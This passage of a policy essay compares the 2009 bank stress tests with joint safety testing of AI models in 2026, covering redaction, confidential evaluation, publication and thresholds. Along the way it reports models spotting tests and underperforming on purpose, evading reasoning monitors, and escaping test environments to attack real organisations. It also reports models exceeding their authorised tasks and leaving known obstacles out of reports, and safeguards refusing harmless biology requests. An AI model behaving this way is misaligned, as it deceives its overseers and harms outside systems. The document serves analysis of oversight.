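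Test results can change greatly when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of runs when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in half of its runs, the testers will measure 5 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test in 90 percent of runs, they will measure 1 percent and may conclude that the new model is safer, when it has only become better at spotting tests. A model that suspects it is being tested for a dangerous ability could also do badly on purpose.

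A joint team has a better chance of catching this than an outsider with ordinary access. It can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its everyday use inside the company, which is part of Apollo's assignment at OpenAI. It can read the model's unedited reasoning, which Transluce will be able to do. It can also train the model briefly on tasks like those in the test. If the score jumps after very little training, the model probably had much of the ability already. None of these checks is conclusive, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the settings that testers chose.

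### Tests that reach the real world

An AI test can harm people who have nothing to do with it, whereas a mistake in a bank's loss calculation did not destroy any loans. Hugging Face was not a participant in OpenAI's test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Tom's Guide reports that METR is investigating these incidents too.

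More testing raises the chance of an accident. Suppose each large hacking test has a 1 percent chance of reaching an outside system. If ten developers each run four such tests in a year, the chance that at least one test reaches an outside system is about 33 percent. A joint programme that repeated every developer's tests would double the number of tests and, unless the joint team took better precautions, raise that chance to about 55 percent.

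A team that runs the same kind of test at every developer can require the same safeguards each time, such as no physical connection to the internet, an outside monitor with the power to stop the test, and a named person for victims to call. When a government team designs a test and a company hosts it, someone also has to accept responsibility for any damage before the test begins.

The easiest way to keep a model from recognising a test is to make its surroundings more realistic, with live websites and working accounts, but the model could use these to reach systems outside the test. An obviously artificial network is safer but easier to recognise. A model that believes everything around it is simulated might also attack a real server, thinking it is part of the exercise. For the most dangerous abilities, a sealed environment is worth some loss of realism, because the joint team can look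 for evaluation awareness afterwards but can't undo a break-in.

### Comparing developers without sharing their secrets

Redactions have already made METR's findings hard to check. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The concern about rivals is serious but also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot judge how many of the redactions it applies to.

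By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the terms let the company veto all of it. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less to redact. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence but limits what they can publish.

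Secrecy between developers is a separate obstacle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies fear evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and that one measure under discussion would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That might protect trade secrets, but it would also rule out horizontal review. METR's internal rules have a similar effect, because it gives each unreleased model a codename and lets only the researchers working on that model see its answers (METR 2026).

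The data pooling of 2009 solved this problem because only the agencies saw every bank's details. For AI, a few public officials could compare the developers' results. They would have a legal duty of secrecy and be banned from joining a developer for some time afterwards. Each developer would see its own results and, if enough companies took part to hide individual scores, an average. If only two developers took part and the average was 40 percent, one that scored 25 could work out that the other scored 55. If five took part, it could work out only that the other four averaged about 44.

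This arrangement would also reduce the competition-law problem. American and European law both restrict agreements between competitors, and direct exchanges of sensitive information can be evidence of such an agreement. Sharing a test score for a released model is fairly harmless, and OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models when they tested each other's systems in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. A rival that sees a score for an unreleased model learns how far ahead or behind it is, and perhaps when to launch. If each company reports separately to an agency that passes nothing on, the rivals have much less information they could use to coordinate, though they would still need legal advice before agreeing on what to do about the results.

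But developers have to trust the agency. No law settles the American centre's powers, and its closeness to the White House might worry a company in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic. The Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. The AI Office has a firmer legal basis, including a duty to protect confidential information, but American developers may be reluctant to show a foreign authority how they train their models.

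Technical methods can also hide some of the data from the testers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute, and another arrangement in which Google could not see the evaluator's questions. Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that the American centre has worked on such methods with the non-profit OpenMined since March 2026. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported in July that NIST has also opened a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds. These methods suit a fixed list of questions, but they are of little use for interviewing staff or finding out why 700 agents joined an attack.

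Some tests of biological, chemical and nuclear knowledge involve classified information, so a joint team needs members with security clearances. NIST's agreements allow for this, and experts from several American agencies already take part. But British or EU testers may not be allowed to see a classified American test, which makes it hard for the institutes to repeat each other's work. The developer's own engineers may also lack clearances. SunTrust found errors in the Federal Reserve's arithmetic because it could see its own figures, but a developer that learns only that its model failed a secret test cannot check the result this way.

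## Publishing AI results and deciding what follows from them

In 2009 every bank wanted supervisors to find low losses, but AI developers have reasons to want both high and low capability scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, it described the model as its most capable widely released model and its first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Customers see a high score as a reason to buy, regulators see it as a warning, and attackers may use it to choose which model to try.

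### Why a developer may want a high score or a low one

A developer has reason to bias its results upward or downward, depending on the audience. A high score helps it when a security company is choosing a model, but a score just below a threshold lets it avoid duties that would delay the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives each company reason to look powerful and to release on time.

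Exaggeration is easier to catch than understatement, because an examiner can rerun a claimed attack but cannot easily tell whether a better attempt at a failed one would have succeeded.

OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be too high, because some of the software flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then attacked through a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

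The Critical rating also made Astra less useful to most security customers. Defenders often need a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that shows whether a flaw is dangerous. Astra completed only 2.4 percent of requests for one under its ordinary safeguards, compared with 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. A company that wanted only publicity would therefore have had good reason to avoid the rating.

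One of OpenAI's published results weakens trust in its others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models write out their reasoning, and monitoring software reads it for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Any low score on a dangerous ability is therefore less reassuring, because the model may not have tried. However, in these tests people had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

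On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. In the shorter overview, OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but omits this caution. People who read only a summary can easily miss such a qualification.

### What OpenAI held back

Publishing one bank's shortfall could start a run on that bank. With AI, the score usually does less harm than the details behind it, which might help someone repeat the attack. The system card has several examples of where OpenAI drew the line:

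| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a widely used browser | Astra escaped the browser's protections after 29 hours on one version, and after 12 more hours on the official release | Product name, configuration and method |
| Attack on an operating system | Astra gained higher privileges within 12 hours | Product name, configuration and method |
| 22 challenges on software like that in OpenAI's own systems | Astra solved 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1 | The affected software |
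| Biological threat scenarios | OpenAI uses three, each with a different pathogen and attacker | Their contents, which OpenAI showed to some outside experts |
| Internal report on safeguards | A summary | Details that could help attackers |

Some of this secrecy can end soon. OpenAI could name the browser and operating system at little risk once their makers have repaired the flaws. But a scenario for a biological attack may stay dangerous for decades.

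Until then, outsiders cannot check how the word "hardened" was applied, and the rating depends on it. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's staff reported success against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

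The difference may arise because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents and work for more than a day, or because the two companies mean different things by "hardened". I don't think the disagreement discredits the rating. Two successes are weak evidence for "many" systems, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted its own vague threshold strictly.

### Four ways to publish

An agency that had tested several developers could publish the results in at least four ways:

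| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full results for each developer | Outsiders can check and compare them | Some details help attackers |
| A graded level for each danger | Easy to understand and to attach duties to | Hides differences within a level |
| Combined figures for all developers | Protects trade secrets | Does not identify the model that needs restricting |
| Full results to governments, a summary to the public | Officials can check sensitive evidence | The public has to trust the summary |

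OpenAI's November 2026 release of GPT-6.2 shows how quickly a grade can become uninformative. OpenAI rated both versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cyberattacks, the same grade it gave GPT-6 Astra. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5 percent of attempts on recent browser flaws, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5 percent at a quarter of the price per token. Someone who saw only the grade would not know that the success rate had risen by 70 percent, or that nearly all of the increase was also available in the cheaper model.

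Combined figures worked tolerably for Japan's banks in 2002 and 2003, but they suit AI badly. If an agency announced that one of five developers had a model able to attack hardened systems, a hospital's security staff would not know which model to block or watch for, and the other four developers would fall under suspicion. Reporters would probably identify the developer with the model within days.

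The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the fourth option, since the AI Office gets the full report and the public gets at most a summary. OpenAI's safeguards report follows the same pattern, except that the system card mentions only OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and leadership as users of the full version. The same two groups also decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

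Government institutes have no settled practice for publishing results either. The British institute published its Claude Mythos results without stating whether safeguards were on, and the American centre has had to stop publishing.

Publishing some results and restricting others would probably work best. Attack methods and biological scenarios should go only to governments. There is much less reason to hide a model's score, the number of attempts, the computing budget or the state of the safeguards. Outsiders need this information to compare developers, and it would rarely help anyone carry out an attack.

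### What would count as a shortfall

A shortfall was an amount of money in the 2009 tests, but for AI it would mean that a developer's safeguards were too weak for the abilities testers had measured in its model. A model that could not help an attacker would need few safeguards, while a very capable one might need more than its developer had.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a rule of this kind. The company promises not to release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have adequate safeguards during development. Outsiders could check which banks had failed in 2009, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether Astra passed, because the framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently."

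OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests that used tricks to get round its rules, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once. If a second safeguard stopped 95 percent of what the model let through, the chance over ten attempts would fall to about 4 percent, unless the same tricks defeated both safeguards.

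For example, a regulator could define the shortfall by what hired attackers achieve. It might give them 1,000 hours to find a method that reliably defeats a Critical model's safeguards. If they found one, the developer would have to block it and then face a second team with the same time limit. OpenAI already does something similar without a public pass mark. Four private companies looked for serious weaknesses in Astra's safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, while OpenAI's own searches found some, which it then tried to fix.

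The threshold for dangerous ability also needs to be fixed in advance. OpenAI used four main tests for the Critical level in biology, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. On one, about how mutations change the way a human protein works, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. On another, about which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI admitted that some of the thresholds were difficult to set, and surveyed 14 outside experts about three of them. But it introduced those three tests in the same document as Astra's scores, so an outsider cannot confirm whether the thresholds were set before the scores were known. The Federal Reserve's late explanation of its capital measures invited similar suspicion.

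### Why the deadline has to work differently

The ten banks stayed open while they raised capital, which was safe because the capital was meant to cover losses that had not yet happened. An AI model with weak safeguards can do harm on its first day of use, so access has to be restricted before the safeguards are fixed. A regulator might require a developer to limit access within a day, submit a plan within a month, and keep the limits in place until a second test shows that the fix works.

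A fixed deadline for improving an AI system's safeguards could do harm. A bank could cover its capital shortfall with money from any willing investor, but better safeguards may depend on research that nobody can finish on schedule. A developer with one week left would be tempted to claim that its safeguards were adequate when they weren't.

The right restriction also depends on the danger. OpenAI distinguishes people's misuse of Astra from harmful actions that Astra takes without anyone's authorisation. Limiting sales to vetted customers helps with misuse but does much less about unauthorised actions, which can happen while a company is training the model or using it internally.

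### Three decisions in 2026

Developers have already had to decide what a bad result should lead to, and in each case below the company judged itself.

| Decision | Who set the threshold | Who judged | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Delay, then release with limited cyber abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | OpenAI | No release |
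| Anthropic's promise to pause, February | Anthropic | Anthropic | A weaker promise |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained on 18 August that the company was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and restarted its largest paused run on 28 August. It announced the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

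According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. The preset rule therefore seems to have had some effect, although the Hugging Face attack would have put pressure on OpenAI anyway. But OpenAI set the threshold, decided the safeguards were strong enough and stood to earn money from the release. Outsiders also had almost no time, just two days, to question the rating or the remedy.

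The restriction has become harder to interpret since GPT-6.2 went on general sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* notes that two weeks earlier OpenAI had limited comparable abilities to vetted security teams, and concludes that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. That goes a little too far, because ordinary users get GPT-6.2 with tighter default limits. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. But in early tests the new models were easier to trick into breaking their rules, and OpenAI had to adjust what they refuse. PYMNTS's advice is still sensible for a bank that cannot check how well the adjustment worked.

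OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI did not give the model's hacking ability as the reason. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the *Wall Street Journal* article that broke the news did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

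The missing scores matter because seven weeks later OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models with a fault similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The new models may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September. An outsider could tell which of these happened if they had both sets of scores and a fixed pass mark.

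Cancelling a release also leaves the risk inside the company. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (Israel National News) reports Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe internally too, but sets an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

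Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if only the more careful company stops, a less careful one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. But a promise to pause is most valuable when the race is close, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners, and the new condition removes the promise in that situation. A similar rule in 2009 would have required Citigroup to raise more capital only if JPMorgan was far behind. The supervisors avoided this problem by giving all nineteen banks the same rule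 on the same day.

Anthropic's later statements fit the view that developers should slow down together or not at all. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue. In September its leaders called on the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the call.

### What could take the place of the Treasury's money

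The Treasury's backstop could cover a bank's capital shortfall, which also made the shortfall safer to report. Public money cannot directly fill a gap in an AI developer's safeguards, but it might still make the gap easier to admit.

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a week from a model and needs eight weeks to repair its safeguards. Admitting the problem would cost it $800 million in sales. If it says nothing, it has a 20 percent chance of being found out and losing $2 billion, which is an average loss of $400 million. A company that cared only about money would keep quiet. It would admit the problem if public help reduced the cost of doing so to $300 million, or if inspections raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent.

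The following forms of help are illustrations:

- **A shared pause.** If one developer reported a shortfall, the government would test rival models of similar ability and restrict any with the same weakness. The honest company would lose fewer customers to its competitors.
- **Emergency staff and secure computers.** A public team would help contain the model and test the repair, which would be most useful to a small developer.
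- **Help for likely victims.** The government would pay for urgent repairs at hospitals, utilities and small software projects before the model went on general sale.
- **Temporary public purchases.** Public bodies would buy supervised access for defensive work while the developer could not sell to everyone.

Helping likely victims looks like the best use of public money, since it reduces the harm even if the developer's repair fails. It would do little against biological attacks, which software updates can't prevent. A shared pause comes closest to solving Anthropic's problem, but it requires legal powers over every serious competitor, including foreign ones. Public purchases might make a company less careful, because the government would be paying for its delays. The Treasury asked for convertible preferred stock in return for its capital, and a developer should have to give up something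 comparable.

### Would publication calm people, and should it?

Publishing a shortfall could plausibly steady the public even without a backstop. People who know only that a model is "dangerous" can imagine almost anything. Irregular's finding that Astra failed against fully hardened targets limits what they have reason to fear. A developer that reports bad news may also find it easier to convince people of good news later, even if its honesty doesn't make its product seem safe. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement, although he did not expect its precautions to be enough if they were ever badly needed.

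Publishing AI results might cause alarm that the 2009 results did not. In 2009, regulators could state the banks' shortfall as a manageable dollar total and promise that it would be filled. An agency that announced a serious gap in a model's safeguards could do neither. A hospital with old software might learn that it was exposed and have no money to fix the problem.

Fear can cause a run that brings down a sound bank, but it does not make an AI model better at hacking. It can still do harm if a high score leads a rival to rush out its own model or a government to ban useful tools. But a worried hospital that repairs its systems early makes itself safer.

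Reassurance is a poor main aim for publishing AI results. Restoring confidence was a legitimate goal in 2009 because confidence was part of what kept a bank alive. AI results should help people decide what to repair, restrict or permit. Sometimes they will show that a danger is smaller than people thought, provided the testers can show that the model was using its full ability. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards blocked 4.7 percent of harmless biology requests, compared with 1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If better tests showed that Astra added little to the danger, OpenAI could let through more of researchers' harmless requests.
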